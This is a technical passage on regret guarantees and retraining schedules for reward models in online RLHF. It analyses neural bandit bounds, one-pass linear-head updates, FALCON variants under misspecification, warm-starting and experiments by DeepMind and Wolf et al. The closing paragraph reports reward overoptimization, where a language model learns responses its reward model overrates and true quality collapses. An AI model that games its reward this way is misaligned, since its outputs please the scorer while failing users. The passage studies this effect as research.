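The bound $RG\sqrt T$ grows like $\sqrt T$ if the radius $R$ stays fixed. But to fit $T$ unrelated values, the weights have to move a roughly constant distance in each of $T$ separate directions, so $R$ must grow like $\sqrt T$. The bound then grows like $T$, which is consistent with the coin-flip example.

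The paper's criticism of earlier methods involves the same difficulty. The paper shows that the regret bounds for NeuralUCB and Neural Thompson Sampling, two algorithms that estimate uncertainty from the network's gradients, can grow at least as fast as $T$. These bounds depend on the effective dimension, which is nearly proportional to the number of inputs if all the inputs are sufficiently different. With four actions, 200,000 rounds, and the paper's measure of difference and the regularization parameter both set to 1, the effective dimension is at least 40,000. A label on one input then provides little information about the others, regardless of the training method.

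### Experiments with NeuSquareCB and NeuFastCB

The experiments turn six classification datasets into bandit problems: covertype, fashion, MagicTelescope, mushroom, Plants and shuttle. Each class is an action, and the learner gets a reward of 1 for choosing the correct class. To make the order of the examples work against the learner, the experimenters sample all classes equally for the first 500 rounds, then increase the share of the class with the lowest accuracy after every 500 rounds.

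The paper compares its algorithms with four baselines: NeuralUCB, Neural Thompson Sampling, NeuralEpsilon (which uses $\varepsilon$-greedy), and EE-Net (which trains a second network to estimate how much an action might gain from exploration). Over 20 runs, NeuFastCB had lower regret than all four baselines on every dataset. Both new algorithms gave steady results, while the baselines varied a lot between runs.

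These results support the exploration rules more than the regret theorem. The networks had 100 hidden units, used ReLU activations rather than the smooth ones the proof requires, and ran without the random perturbation. Each example had one correct class, so the labels were noiseless. Still, ordinary online gradient steps on a small network worked well under a shifting mix of classes, though this is a milder test than an arbitrary sequence chosen by an adversary.

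### Checking the conditions for a language model

Suppose a developer finetunes every layer of a language model as a reward model with AdamW, a common optimizer. The table compares this setup with the conditions required for the proof in *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression*. Here, $\lambda_0$ measures how different the inputs are.

| The proof needs | Finetuning a language model with AdamW |
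|---|---|
| A fully connected network | A transformer with attention layers |
| Width of at least order $T^5/\lambda_0^6$ | Llama-3-8B has a width of 4,096 |
| Weights within about $\sqrt T/\lambda_0$ of their starting values in each hidden layer | No limit on the distance, though finetuning usually changes each weight only slightly |
| Linearly independent gradients for all inputs, so that $\lambda_0 > 0$ | Repeated comparisons break this condition, and near-duplicates make $\lambda_0$ small |
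| Plain gradient steps that shrink like $1/t$ | Rescaled steps with momentum and weight decay |
| One step per label | Usually one step per batch |
| For the KL loss, labels strictly between 0 and 1 | Each choice gives a label of 0 or 1 |

The width condition fails by the largest margin. If we ignore constants and set $\lambda_0 = 1$, a width of 4,096 is enough for only five labels. For 200,000 labels, the network would need about $3\times10^{26}$ units per layer. Halving $\lambda_0$ multiplies the required width by 64.

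The $\sqrt T$ bound needs less width, proportional to $T$, because $\epsilon T$ only has to stay below about $\sqrt T$. But the constant depends heavily on depth. The paper's bound on the second derivatives has the form $c_H/\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the width. For 32 layers, the depth of Llama-3-8B, $c_H$ is more than 33,000 even in a favorable case, while $\sqrt m$ is 64 at that model's width of 4,096. So the bound doesn't show that a network of this size is close to linear, even if we ignore the difference in architecture.

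The total distance can also be large when each weight changes only a little. AdamW divides each gradient coordinate by a running estimate of its typical size, so weights with small gradients can move about as far as weights with large ones. With a learning rate of 0.00001, 1,000 steps can move each weight by roughly 0.01. Across eight billion weights, this can add up to a distance of nearly 900. The $\sqrt T$ bound is proportional to the radius of the ball. AdamW's weight decay also pulls the weights towards zero instead of towards their starting values.

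None of this means that finetuning with AdamW has high regression regret. The bound just doesn't tell us whether it does.

### Updating a linear head after each comparison

Li and colleagues avoid these problems by freezing the language model. Its last layer provides $d$ features $\phi(x,y)$ for each response, and the response's reward is $\langle\phi(x,y),\theta\rangle$. Only the vector $\theta$, called the linear head, changes during training. *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling*, the final version of the work, presents the method as an alternative to retraining the reward model from scratch on a growing dataset at every iteration.

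Let $z_t$ be the difference between the feature lists of the two responses in comparison $t$, and let $y_t$ be 1 if the rater prefers the first response and 0 otherwise. The update is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\tilde H_t^{-1}\big(\sigma(\langle z_t,\theta_t\rangle)-y_t\big)\,z_t ,$$

followed by a projection if $\theta$ becomes too long. Without the matrix, this would be the ordinary gradient step on the log loss. The matrix $\tilde H_t$ starts as a multiple $\lambda$ of the identity and adds up the curvature of the loss over all comparisons so far. It records how much the data has revealed about each direction of $\theta$, and the update takes smaller steps in directions that are already well known. This is a form of online mirror descent, which generalizes gradient descent by changing how it measures distance.

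Suppose there is only one feature, every comparison has $z_t = 1$, and each response has won 200 of 400 comparisons. Each comparison contributes a curvature of 1/4, for a total of 100. If the first response wins the next comparison, the gradient has size 1/2. With $\eta = 1$ and negligible $\lambda$, the estimated score gap rises by about 0.005. Refitting by maximum likelihood, which minimizes the total log loss on all 401 labels, would also raise it by about 0.005.

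The computation and memory needed for an update don't depend on how many labels came before. For $d = 4{,}096$, the matrix has about 17 million entries and takes up 67 megabytes at 32-bit precision. The learner can discard each comparison after using it. Refitting after every label requires storing all the comparisons, and its total computation over $T$ labels grows like $T^2\log T$, compared with $T$ for the one-pass method.

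### The regret bound

Li and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the error of $\theta_t$ satisfies

$$\big|\langle z,\theta_t-\theta^*\rangle\big| \le \beta\,\|z\|_{H_t^{-1}} \quad\text{for every } z \text{ and } t,$$

where $\theta^*$ is the true head, $H_t$ is the matrix before the current comparison's curvature enters it, and $\|z\|_{H_t^{-1}} = \sqrt{z^\top H_t^{-1}z}$. The factor $\beta$ is of order $\sqrt d$, up to logarithms. For each prompt, the algorithm rules out responses that are clearly worse than another response. From the rest, it shows the rater the pair whose score difference is most uncertain.

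The best response is never ruled out while the error bound holds. A response that remains can be worse than the best one only by about the uncertainty in their score difference, and the chosen pair is at least as uncertain. The average reward lost on the two responses is therefore at most $2\beta\|z_t\|_{H_t^{-1}}$. These uncertainties shrink as comparisons accumulate, and over $T$ rounds they add up to order $\sqrt{\kappa dT}$, where $1/\kappa$ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the possible score differences. Multiplying by $\beta$ gives a regret of order

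$$d\sqrt{\kappa T}.$$

The bound holds for any sequence of prompts. It assumes Bradley–Terry preferences and a true reward that is linear in the frozen features.

The same inequality shows that the one-pass update is an online regression oracle. The logistic curve's slope is at most 1/4, so the error in the predicted probability is at most a quarter of the error in the score difference. Squaring this bound and summing over the rounds gives a total squared error of order $\kappa d^2$, up to logarithms. The update therefore satisfies Assumption 2b, and MinMaxDB could use it as its oracle.

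For refitting by maximum likelihood, Li and colleagues cite a regret bound of order $d\kappa\sqrt T$, which is larger than the bound for gradient updates by a factor of $\sqrt\kappa$. They measured $\kappa \approx 172$ during training, so the factor is about 13. These are both upper bounds, so the gap doesn't show that refitting predicts worse. The older analysis of refitting treats every comparison as if it came from the flattest part of the logistic curve, while the new analysis of gradient updates uses the slope at the current estimate. A similar analysis might improve the bound for refitting too.

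With 4,096 features, $d\sqrt T$ was already too large to be useful, and the factor $\kappa$ makes both bounds larger. Ignoring logarithms, at $\kappa = 172$ the one-pass bound falls below one unit of reward per round only after about 2.9 billion comparisons, and the refitting bound only after about 500 billion.

The theorem's settings are also impractical. If all feature lists have length at most 1 and no score difference exceeds 5, the theorem sets $\lambda$ to about 1.9 million. Each comparison adds at most 1 to the matrix in any direction, so 200,000 comparisons would still add far less than $\lambda$, and the head would learn very slowly.

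### The Llama-3-8B experiment

Li and colleagues tested the method on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 prompts. They trained only a linear head on 4,096 frozen features from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The preference labels came from GPT-4's ratings of the responses, not from human raters.

In the main comparison, each method trained on 6,400 comparisons in batches of eight. The methods picked pairs either at random or by highest uncertainty. The table gives the accuracy on held-out comparisons and the training time, averaged over five runs.

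| Choice of pairs | Training method | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Maximum likelihood | 69.51% ± 0.5 | 4,876 s |
| Most uncertain | Maximum likelihood | 69.82% ± 0.4 | 4,982 s |
| Random | One-pass | 68.97% ± 0.6 | 1,456 s |
| Most uncertain | One-pass | 70.43% ± 0.3 | 1,489 s |

The one-pass method was about 3.3 times faster than maximum likelihood. Its accuracy was slightly lower when both methods used random pairs and slightly higher when both used uncertain pairs. All four accuracies differ by less than 1.5 percentage points, so the experiment is better evidence that one-pass training saves time than that it improves accuracy.

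With 30,000 randomly chosen comparisons, the one-pass method learned faster than stochastic gradient descent, especially over the first 10,000. Its advantage shrank when both methods used Adam, the optimizer from which AdamW derives. Li and colleagues suggest that Adam already captures some of the same curvature information. A developer who trains with AdamW might therefore gain less from the one-pass method than one who trains with stochastic gradient descent.

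The implementation also differs from the algorithm in the theorem. It approximates the matrix step with three iterations of a numerical solver and skips the projection. As printed, it uses the curvature of the current loss plus a damping term that can grow during training, instead of adding up the curvature of all past comparisons. The regret bound therefore doesn't strictly apply to the method tested in the experiment.

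In a second experiment, closer to the full RLHF loop, Li and colleagues split the data into 20 chunks and updated both the reward model and a one-billion-parameter language model after each chunk. A separate reward model supplied the preferences. Their way of choosing response pairs earned more reward than choosing at random, choosing the two best responses, or choosing the best and the worst. This suggests the method can work while the language model changes, although the experiment didn't compare one-pass updates with refits.

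### What changes when every layer trains

The one-pass method can discard old comparisons because the features never change. Suppose a reward model has two features, accuracy and length, and has learned the head $(1,0)$, which rewards accuracy and ignores length. If an update to the lower layers swapped the two features, the same head would reward length and ignore accuracy. The matrix would still record high confidence in the head, so later corrections would be small. Real updates change features more gradually, but the regret proof requires fixed features. Li and colleagues leave changing features to future work.

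We could instead apply the one-pass method to all the weights, using the network's gradients at the start of training as fixed features. For an eight-billion-parameter model, the matrix would have $6.4\times10^{19}$ entries, and the regret bound would include a factor of eight billion. The guarantee would also require the network to stay close to linear in its weights during training, and existing bounds don't show that a language model would do so.

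The wide-network analysis covers networks in which every layer is trained, but it requires the gradients to stay almost the same throughout training, so the network's features hardly change. If finetuning the lower layers improves a reward model by giving it better features, the analysis does not account for that improvement.

A developer who stores the comparisons can recompute their features after each change to the lower layers and retrain the head on all the labels. This would repair the swapped features in the example, but the computation needed for each update would grow with the number of stored comparisons.

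## Refitting by stochastic gradient descent instead of exact least squares

A developer who retrains every layer of a reward model on stored comparisons uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which doesn't normally return the exact least-squares fit that the basic version of FALCON requires. FALCON+ accepts any fitting procedure, so SGD always formally counts as an offline oracle. But the regret bound is useful only if the SGD fit's error is small and keeps shrinking as labels accumulate.

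### Three sources of error

Take one epoch with exploration rule $p$, and let $R(f)$ be the excess risk of $f$ on that epoch's distribution. Let $f_p$ be the function in $\mathcal{F}$ with the lowest excess risk, $f_{\mathrm{LS}}$ the exact least-squares fit to the epoch's $n$ labels, and $\hat f$ the network that SGD returns. Then

$$R(\hat f) = \underbrace{R(\hat f) - R(f_{\mathrm{LS}})}_{\text{optimization}} + \underbrace{R(f_{\mathrm{LS}}) - R(f_p)}_{\text{sampling}} + \underbrace{R(f_p)}_{\text{misspecification}} .$$

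More labels reduce the sampling error but don't remove misspecification. The optimization error depends on the training method, and no theorem guarantees that it shrinks for a reward network. It can even be negative, because a network large enough to memorize noisy choices may predict badly if it fits them all exactly, and stopping early can then lower the excess risk. So the training loss doesn't measure this error.

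Substituting the sum into FALCON+'s regret bound gives, up to constants,

$$T\sqrt{K\,(\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{opt}} + \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{samp}} + \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{mis}})} .$$

If the total error falls like $1/n$, regret grows like $\sqrt T$. If the error levels off at 0.01, the regret bound grows in proportion to $T$. With four responses, and ignoring constant factors, the bound is $\sqrt{4 \times 0.01} = 0.2$ per round, or 40,000 over 200,000 rounds. The constant of 14.3 in the proof raises the 0.2 to 2.9, which is too large to guarantee anything. With 1,000 functions, the sampling error is about $6.9/n$ and falls below 0.01 after roughly 700 labels, so later labels hardly improve the bound.

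A mean squared error of 0.01 can lower the reward this much because the error may all come from one response. If the algorithm picks uniformly among four responses and the model is wrong by 0.2 on only one of them, the mean squared error is $0.2^2/4 = 0.01$. If the model's prediction for the best response is 0.2 too low, the learner may choose a response that is almost 0.2 worse.

The error also determines how much FALCON+ has to explore. With a total error of 0.01, its formula $\gamma = \tfrac12\sqrt{K/\mathcal{E}}$ keeps $\gamma$ at 10 for the whole run. A developer who counted only the sampling error would raise $\gamma$ to about 120 after an epoch of 100,000 labels, far beyond what the proof allows.

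A developer can estimate the total error after each epoch. Suppose two raters from the same pool independently label each pair in a random held-out sample, giving $y_1$ and $y_2$. If the model predicts probability $\hat P$ and the true probability is $P^*$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat P - y_1)(\hat P - y_2)\big] = (\hat P - P^*)^2,$$

because the noise in the two labels is independent. About 15,600 pairs give a standard error of at most roughly 0.002 when choices are close to even. This is enough to distinguish an error of 0.01 from zero, though not to tell whether it comes from optimization or misspecification.

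### How a misspecified model can get worse with more data

Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey (2021), in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles*, simulate FALCON+ on a problem with two actions. The context $x$ is uniform between 0 and 1. Action 1 has a mean reward of 1 if $x > 0.5$ and 0 otherwise, while action 2 has a mean reward of 0.5 for every $x$. The algorithm uses a reward model that is linear in $x$, which is wrong for action 1.

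A linear model is good enough for this problem if the data cover all contexts. The best straight line for action 1 is $1.5x - 0.25$, which crosses 0.5 at the right place, $x = 0.5$. But once FALCON+ has learned this line, it rarely plays action 1 below $x = 0.5$. Nearly all the new data on action 1 then have an average reward of 1, so the next fit is close to a constant 1, and the algorithm plays action 1 everywhere. Regret is then 0.25 per round. Playing action 1 everywhere produces data from all contexts again, so the next fit is close to the original line, and the cycle repeats. Averaged over 50 simulations, regret per round first falls and then rises.

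Keeping the old data doesn't necessarily prevent drift. In *Tractable contextual bandits beyond realizability*, Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey (2021) find a similar drift with LinUCB, an algorithm that adds an uncertainty bonus to linear predictions. After a few hundred observations its model is close to the best line, but the data it then collects pull the model away from it. A reward model could drift the same way if the language model stopped writing the kinds of responses that had kept the reward model's scores accurate.

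### Epsilon-FALCON and Safe-FALCON

Epsilon-FALCON, from the paper with the LinUCB example, prevents this drift by reserving a fraction $\epsilon$ of each epoch for uniformly random actions. The refit minimizes squared error on the remaining data, but only among functions that fit the random data almost as well as possible. The model therefore stays close to the best approximation under uniform actions, however skewed the rest of the data becomes. If that approximation has mean squared error $b$, the regret for linear models with $d$ parameters is of order

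$$\sqrt{KTd} + KT\sqrt{b/\sqrt{\epsilon}} + \epsilon T,$$

up to logarithmic factors. With the best choice of $\epsilon$, the last two terms are of order $K^{4/5}b^{2/5}\,T$. For $K = 4$ and $b = 0.01$ this is about 0.48 per round, ignoring constants.

The developer must know $b$ to choose $\epsilon$ this well. The theorem also requires a convex class, which must contain the average of any two of its functions. Networks of a fixed size don't form a convex class, because reproducing the average of two networks generally takes a larger one. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a reward network, although a developer could still use randomly chosen comparisons to check for drift.

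Safe-FALCON, from the paper with the FALCON+ simulation, works with more general classes and doesn't need to know the misspecification. It assumes that the oracle's excess risk is at most $B + \xi(n)$, where $B$ is an unknown constant and $\xi(n)$ is a known rate that shrinks with more data. It sets $\gamma$ from $\xi$ alone, as if $B$ were zero, and watches for signs that this was a mistake:

1. For each past epoch, it computes a lower confidence bound on the average reward of that epoch's exploration rule.
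2. At regular checkpoints, it compares the total reward so far with what the best of these bounds implies, allowing for chance and for the regret FALCON+ would have without misspecification.
3. If the total is too low, it returns permanently to the exploration rule with the best lower bound and stops updating the model.

This works because the usual regret bound holds until $\xi(n)$ falls to about $B$. By then, the algorithm has already used an exploration rule with regret of order $\sqrt{KB}$ per round, and it can return to that rule later. Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove a total regret of order

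$$\sqrt{KB}\,T + \sqrt K \sum_t \sqrt{\xi(n_t)},$$

where $n_t$ is the length of the epoch before round $t$.

With $K = 4$ and $B = 0.01$, the first term is again 0.2 per round. They show that, for some problems, no exploration rule can do better than order $\sqrt{KB}$ if it depends on the context only through a function in the class, as the rules of SquareCB and FALCON do. $B$ is an average over contexts, whereas SquareCB's bound uses the largest error on any context. If a network is wrong by 0.5 on 1% of prompts and right on the rest, $B$ is at most 0.0025 and the Safe-FALCON term is at most 0.1 per round, while SquareCB's extra term would be 5.

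In the theorem, $B$ can come from misspecification, from an optimization error that levels off, or from both, so Safe-FALCON gives a regret bound for SGD refits that never reach the best network in the class. The bound still requires independent contexts, fresh data in each epoch and a valid $\xi$, and nobody has derived such a $\xi$ for finetuning a large reward model.

In the two-action simulation, Safe-FALCON detected the problem some time after epoch 12, and its regret then stayed constant. Detection could take much longer with four responses and 1,000 functions, because the test allows regret of $20.3\sqrt{K\xi}$ per round, which falls below 0.2 only after an epoch of about 285,000 labels.

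Another difficulty with preference data is that if the same exploration rule chooses both responses, each wins half the time however bad the rule is, so total reward doesn't measure the rule's quality. A developer would have to compare the current rule's responses with those of an earlier rule.

### Starting from the last weights

FALCON+ discards old labels so that each refit uses independent data. Starting each refit from the previous weights could recover some of the information in those labels without invalidating the proof, because the starting weights are fixed before the epoch begins. The theorem allows any starting point, but its bound depends on the excess risk of the fitted model, and an old solution can be a bad starting point for a neural network.

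Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained image classifiers on half of a dataset until convergence, then on all of it. They compared these warm-started models with models trained from random weights on all the data. The table shows the validation accuracy of both with the Adam optimizer.

| Dataset and model | Fresh weights | Warm start |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 18-layer ResNet | 78.0% | 74.4% |
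| CIFAR-100, 18-layer ResNet | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| SVHN, 18-layer ResNet | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| SVHN, three-layer network | 76.7% | 69.4% |
| CIFAR-10, logistic regression | 33.8% | 33.3% |

The two halves of the data came from the same distribution, so a changing mix of data can't explain the gap. Training accuracy can't explain it either, because it was equally high for both ResNets on CIFAR-10. The starting weights affected which of many good fits the network reached. Logistic regression, which has a convex loss, showed almost no gap.

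Ash and Adams added 1,000 images at a time and trained to convergence after each addition. As data accumulated, the gap in test accuracy between warm-started networks and networks trained from scratch grew. Even a few passes over the first half of the data were enough to lower the warm-started network's final test accuracy. Some combinations of learning rate and batch size closed the gap, but those runs took about as long as training from scratch, and their final weights had little correlation with the starting ones.

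A simple remedy called shrink-and-perturb worked better. Before each refit, it multiplies every weight by a factor such as 0.6 and adds a little noise. In warm-started networks, new examples produced much larger gradients than old ones, and shrinking the weights reduced this imbalance. With a factor of 0.6, the ResNet was as accurate as one trained from fresh weights and took less time to train.

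Lyle, Sokar and colleagues at Google DeepMind connect the problem to growth in the weights, which makes a step of the same size change the network proportionally less. In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025), they trained convolutional networks on 10%, 50% or 100% of CIFAR-10 for 70 passes, then on the full dataset for another 70. Raising the learning rate again for the second stage, while preventing the weights from growing, gave the same final accuracy for all three starting fractions. Raising the learning rate alone worked less well.

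The best remedy may depend on the network. In the warm-start tests in *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025), weight penalties helped most small models but did not help the larger VGG-16 network. Resetting the last layer or using shrink-and-perturb worked well for VGG-16 but helped small models only slightly.

Larger changes at each refit suit an offline oracle, because the model stays frozen between refits. These changes would be harder to reconcile with the delayed-label bound of Levy and colleagues, which requires predictions to change slowly.

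### Plasticity in language models and reward models

These image experiments don't settle what a developer should do with a reward model. Its initial weights usually come from a pretrained language model, so refitting from them is a kind of warm start. Ash and Adams also tested pretraining on a different dataset. It often helped when the new dataset was small, but random weights frequently did better once the new dataset was large enough. Reward modeling usually has few labels compared with pretraining, which favors pretrained weights over random ones.

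Long training can also make a network slower to learn from new data, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained language models with 5 million to 314 million non-embedding parameters on eight languages in turn. They used five billion tokens for each language and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese and measured how quickly its loss fell.

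All the models eventually learned Vietnamese more slowly, and the smaller ones slowed sooner. For a model with $P$ parameters, the decline began after about $1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.83}$ language blocks. The three smallest models also lost plasticity when all eight languages were mixed, so sudden changes of task weren't necessary for the loss.

If we extrapolate this formula to eight billion parameters, the decline begins after about 10 trillion tokens. A dataset of 200,000 comparisons between 200-token responses contains about 80 million tokens, excluding prompts. Reward training alone is therefore unlikely to cause this kind of decline, though the extrapolation is long and the task is very different. If pretraining has already caused it, returning to the pretrained weights before each refit won't help.

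Finetuning may do damage sooner. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) studies language models trained too long on example responses before reinforcement learning, and finds that their gradients were large but produced little useful change. Its remedies include partly merging the model with its base version and resetting selected neurons. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) finds that early reinforcement learning can make it harder for reasoning models to learn difficult problems later. It links this to earlier work that attributes the problem to features that hardly change, which make a network behave almost like a linear model. The regret proofs for wide networks require the same condition, so a network that satisfies their assumptions may learn poorly.

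Direct evidence on reward models is scarcer. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) searches for responses that a reward model scores incorrectly, adds them to the training data and trains again. On Anthropic's preference data, the training set grew from 42,537 to 46,790 examples. The new model was more robust to altered responses, and its accuracy on ordinary comparisons fell only from 63.3% to 62.7%. Training on a slightly larger dataset can therefore fix some errors with little loss of accuracy, but this result doesn't show which starting weights work best.

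Wolf and colleagues started every reward model from the same pretrained checkpoint with a new random output layer, so their comparison of datasets doesn't test continued training. Refitting from the pretrained weights on all the labels still seems safer, but the evidence against continued training comes mostly from image classifiers. If that takes too much compute, shrink-and-perturb is worth testing, though shrinking pretrained weights could destroy useful features.

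### RIE-Greedy and exploration from random refits

In the decomposition above, an imperfect refit can reduce regret only by lowering the excess risk. *RIE-Greedy* argues that imperfect refits can also help because the randomness in ordinary training makes the learner explore. The algorithm always takes the action with the highest predicted reward. Each refit splits the data at random into training and validation sets, and stops when further training no longer reduces the validation loss. Training stops at different points for different splits, which can change the chosen action.

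The paper analyzes a case with two actions, rewards of 0 or 1, and no context. Training begins with the same prediction for both actions, so stopping immediately leaves a tie that the learner breaks at random. One step of training moves the predictions towards the difference observed in the training half. The validation loss falls only if the validation half has a difference in the same direction.

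Suppose each action has 100 observations, with average rewards of 0.6 and 0.5. The standard error of the difference is 0.07. The two halves disagree about which action is better in about 15% of random splits, which is the two-sided $p$-value for the hypothesis that the actions are equally good. When they disagree, the learner picks at random, so overall it plays the apparently worse action about 7.7% of the time. Thompson sampling, which plays each action with the probability that it is best given the data, would do so about as often, and both methods explore less as evidence accumulates.

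If the learner always took the training step instead of stopping early, it would still pick the apparently worse action in 7.7% of splits, because that is how often the action looks better on the training half. The match with Thompson sampling depends more on holding out half the data. With only 10% held out, the learner picks the worse action in about 16% of rounds if it uses early stopping, because a small validation set is noisy, and in almost none if it doesn't.

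### The email experiments

In a simulation with two actions that pay off 55% and 45% of the time, the method had almost the same regret as Thompson sampling. *RIE-Greedy* then simulates customer responses using a boosted-tree model fitted to data on about 200,000 marketing emails, with 50 possible offers and 113 customer features. The learner is also a boosted-tree model. Each run starts with 1,000 random actions, and the learner refits after every 100 rounds.

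The results depended on the setting:

- *Few features, fixed preferences.* With 18 possible offers and two customer features, greedy choice worked badly without early stopping and much better with it. Carefully tuned versions of FALCON's exploration rule did better still.
- *All features, fixed preferences.* All the methods performed similarly, including greedy choice without early stopping. Customers varied so much that the learner tried many offers anyway.
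- *All features, changing preferences.* Customer preferences shifted gradually between refits 45 and 60. Models with early stopping adapted faster, and extra exploration added little.

These experiments provide reasonable support for trying greedy choice when contexts are varied and refits are frequent. They don't test severe misspecification, because the learner and the simulated customers both use boosted trees. The FALCON comparison uses FALCON's exploration formula but not its epoch schedule, so it doesn't test the algorithm in the theorem. The paper also has no regret bound for problems with contexts.

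### Does the argument extend to reward networks?

*RIE-Greedy* says the idea extends to neural networks but doesn't test it. The simplest Bradley–Terry model behaves the same way. Suppose one parameter, starting at zero, is the score difference between responses A and B. A small gradient step on the log loss moves it towards whichever response won more training comparisons, and the step improves the validation loss only if the same response won more validation comparisons. If A has won 55 of 100 comparisons and the training and validation halves contain 50 each, the learner picks B about 16% of the time.

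The argument fails if training starts from the last reward model. Stopping immediately then leaves the old ranking in place instead of a tie, so the learner repeats its previous choice when evidence is weak. A new random output layer ranks responses arbitrarily instead of tying them, and the amount of randomness doesn't depend on the evidence about each response.

Training a network also stops at the same point for all prompts. If the clearer response wins most validation comparisons, training may continue because the model is learning about clarity, even while it learns a false pattern about rare legal questions. The two-action calculation tests the one difference that matters, whereas a reward model's validation loss averages over thousands of differences. Some developers don't stop early at all. Wolf and colleagues, for example, train each reward model for a fixed five passes.

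The number of refits matters even more. A frozen greedy model makes the same choice for a given prompt and set of candidates throughout an epoch, so all the randomness comes from refitting. The email learner refits 100 or 150 times in a run, but a developer who refits every 25,600 labels gets only seven random draws in 200,000 labels. Within an epoch, the responses the model doesn't choose have probability zero, so FALCON's proof, which divides by these probabilities, doesn't apply. A developer who refits this rarely would still need inverse gap weighting or another explicit exploration rule to get a regret bound from that proof.

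## Periodic and incremental reward-model updates in language-model training

Two experiments test retraining schedules on language models. Asghari and colleagues, who built the DeepMind loop, compared refitting the reward model from its initial weights with updating it incrementally. Wolf and colleagues always refitted theirs from the same starting point but varied the data. Neither experiment sets exploration probabilities from predicted rewards, as SquareCB and FALCON do, so the regret theorems for those algorithms don't apply.

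### The DeepMind experiment

The language model is a nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma, finetuned on example responses but not yet on preferences. A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback stands in for the raters. Its choices are sampled from the Bradley–Terry model. The experiment uses each of 200,000 training prompts once, in random order, so a full run has 3,125 batches of 64 prompts.

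To measure progress, the trained model and the original model both answer 1,000 held-out prompts, always taking the most likely next token. The win rate is the simulated rater's average probability of preferring the trained model's answer, so an unchanged model scores 50%. Asghari and colleagues compare four methods:

- *Offline.* The original language model writes all the responses. The reward model makes one pass over the labels, with one gradient step per batch, and the language model then trains against the finished reward model.
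- *Periodic.* After every 400 batches, or 25,600 choices, both models return to their initial weights and train again on all the labels so far. The new language model writes the responses for the next 400 batches.
- *Online.* After every batch, the reward model takes one gradient step and the language model trains briefly on the new scores. Neither model restarts. The language model writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the rater compares two of them picked at random.
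- *Information-directed.* This method extends the online one with 100 small networks on top of the reward model, each of which predicts the rater's choice. Of the 120 possible pairs of responses, the rater gets the one on which these predictions vary most.

The other three methods did much better than the offline one, and the information-directed method did best. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it matched the win rate that the offline method reached with 200,000, a measured tenfold reduction in labels.

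The paper also gives a figure of 1,000-fold, which is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fit the curve

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac12 (n/a)^{-b}$$

to the win rates after $n$ choices, with separate values of $a$ and $b$ for the offline and information-directed methods. The fitted curves predict that the information-directed method would reach, with one million choices, a win rate that the offline method would need one billion choices to match. Since there were only 200,000 training prompts, this extends the offline curve 5,000 times beyond the data.

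The 1,000-fold figure is sensitive to the fit. Under this formula, the number of offline labels needed grows as a power of the number of information-directed labels. The tenfold and 1,000-fold figures together imply an exponent of about 2.2. If the exponent were 1.9, the gain at one million choices would be about 340-fold instead of 1,000-fold. The formula also assumes that both methods eventually approach a 100% win rate. If the offline method leveled off at a lower win rate than the information-directed method, no number of labels would let it catch up.

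### Schedule, policy updates and queries

The comparison between the offline and periodic methods is the cleanest test of the schedule. Both use the same update rules and train their final models from the initial weights. With equal numbers of labels, they differ mainly in which language model wrote the responses. The periodic method's advantage is therefore good evidence for collecting labels on newer models' responses.

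Asghari and colleagues say that this advantage grows as refits become more frequent, but so does the computation required. The seven refits in a full run process 11,200 batches, compared with 3,125 for the online method's single pass. Refitting after every batch would mean processing about 4.9 million.

The periodic and online methods differ in their schedules and in the number and selection of training pairs. After each batch of choices, the online method trains the language model on 512 ordered pairs of responses, including the pairs that the reward model scores furthest apart. The periodic method uses 128 pairs per batch, all chosen at random.

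The online method also changes the language model's training signal. Normally, the update to a response is proportional to its predicted chance of winning minus one half. If the reward model gives a response a 70% chance, that response gets a signal of +0.2 and its rival gets −0.2. The online method adds a small positive constant to both, which Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge. Without the nudge, performance improved at first, then collapsed. Going back to an earlier checkpoint or lowering the learning rate dealt with the collapse but gave worse results than the nudge. Because the nudge affects performance, we can't attribute a difference between the periodic and online methods to the reward model's update schedule alone.

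The comparison between the online and information-directed methods comes closer to isolating the effect of query choice. The information-directed method trains its 100 extra networks while the rest of the reward model stays frozen, so they affect the model's main scores only through the pairs they select. The method also replaces the reward model's linear output layer with a small network, but this change didn't help the other methods.

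In one example of this selection, the prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative. The pair with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral." A choice between the first two would give the reward model almost no information about sentiment.

The tenfold saving reflects the combined effect of newer responses, different language-model training and better queries. Asghari and colleagues developed all four methods by trial and error, so some of the gap could also reflect how well they tuned each one.

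### Reward models fitted on earlier responses

Wolf and colleagues use much smaller models. Their language model has 410 million parameters and their reward models have 70 or 160 million. A reward model with seven billion parameters stands in for the raters, and its scores, called gold scores, measure true quality. The experiment has four rounds:

1. The current language model writes pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset, and the gold model labels them.
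2. A new reward model, starting from the same pretrained checkpoint each time, trains on the labels.
3. The language model trains against the new reward model for 6,000 steps of PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

The KL divergence between the trained language model and the original measures how far training has moved the model. It is the average, over the trained model's responses, of the logarithm of the ratio between each response's probability under the trained model and its probability under the original. In the first round, gold scores collapsed once the divergence passed about 200, falling below zero, because the language model had learned to produce responses that the reward model overrated.

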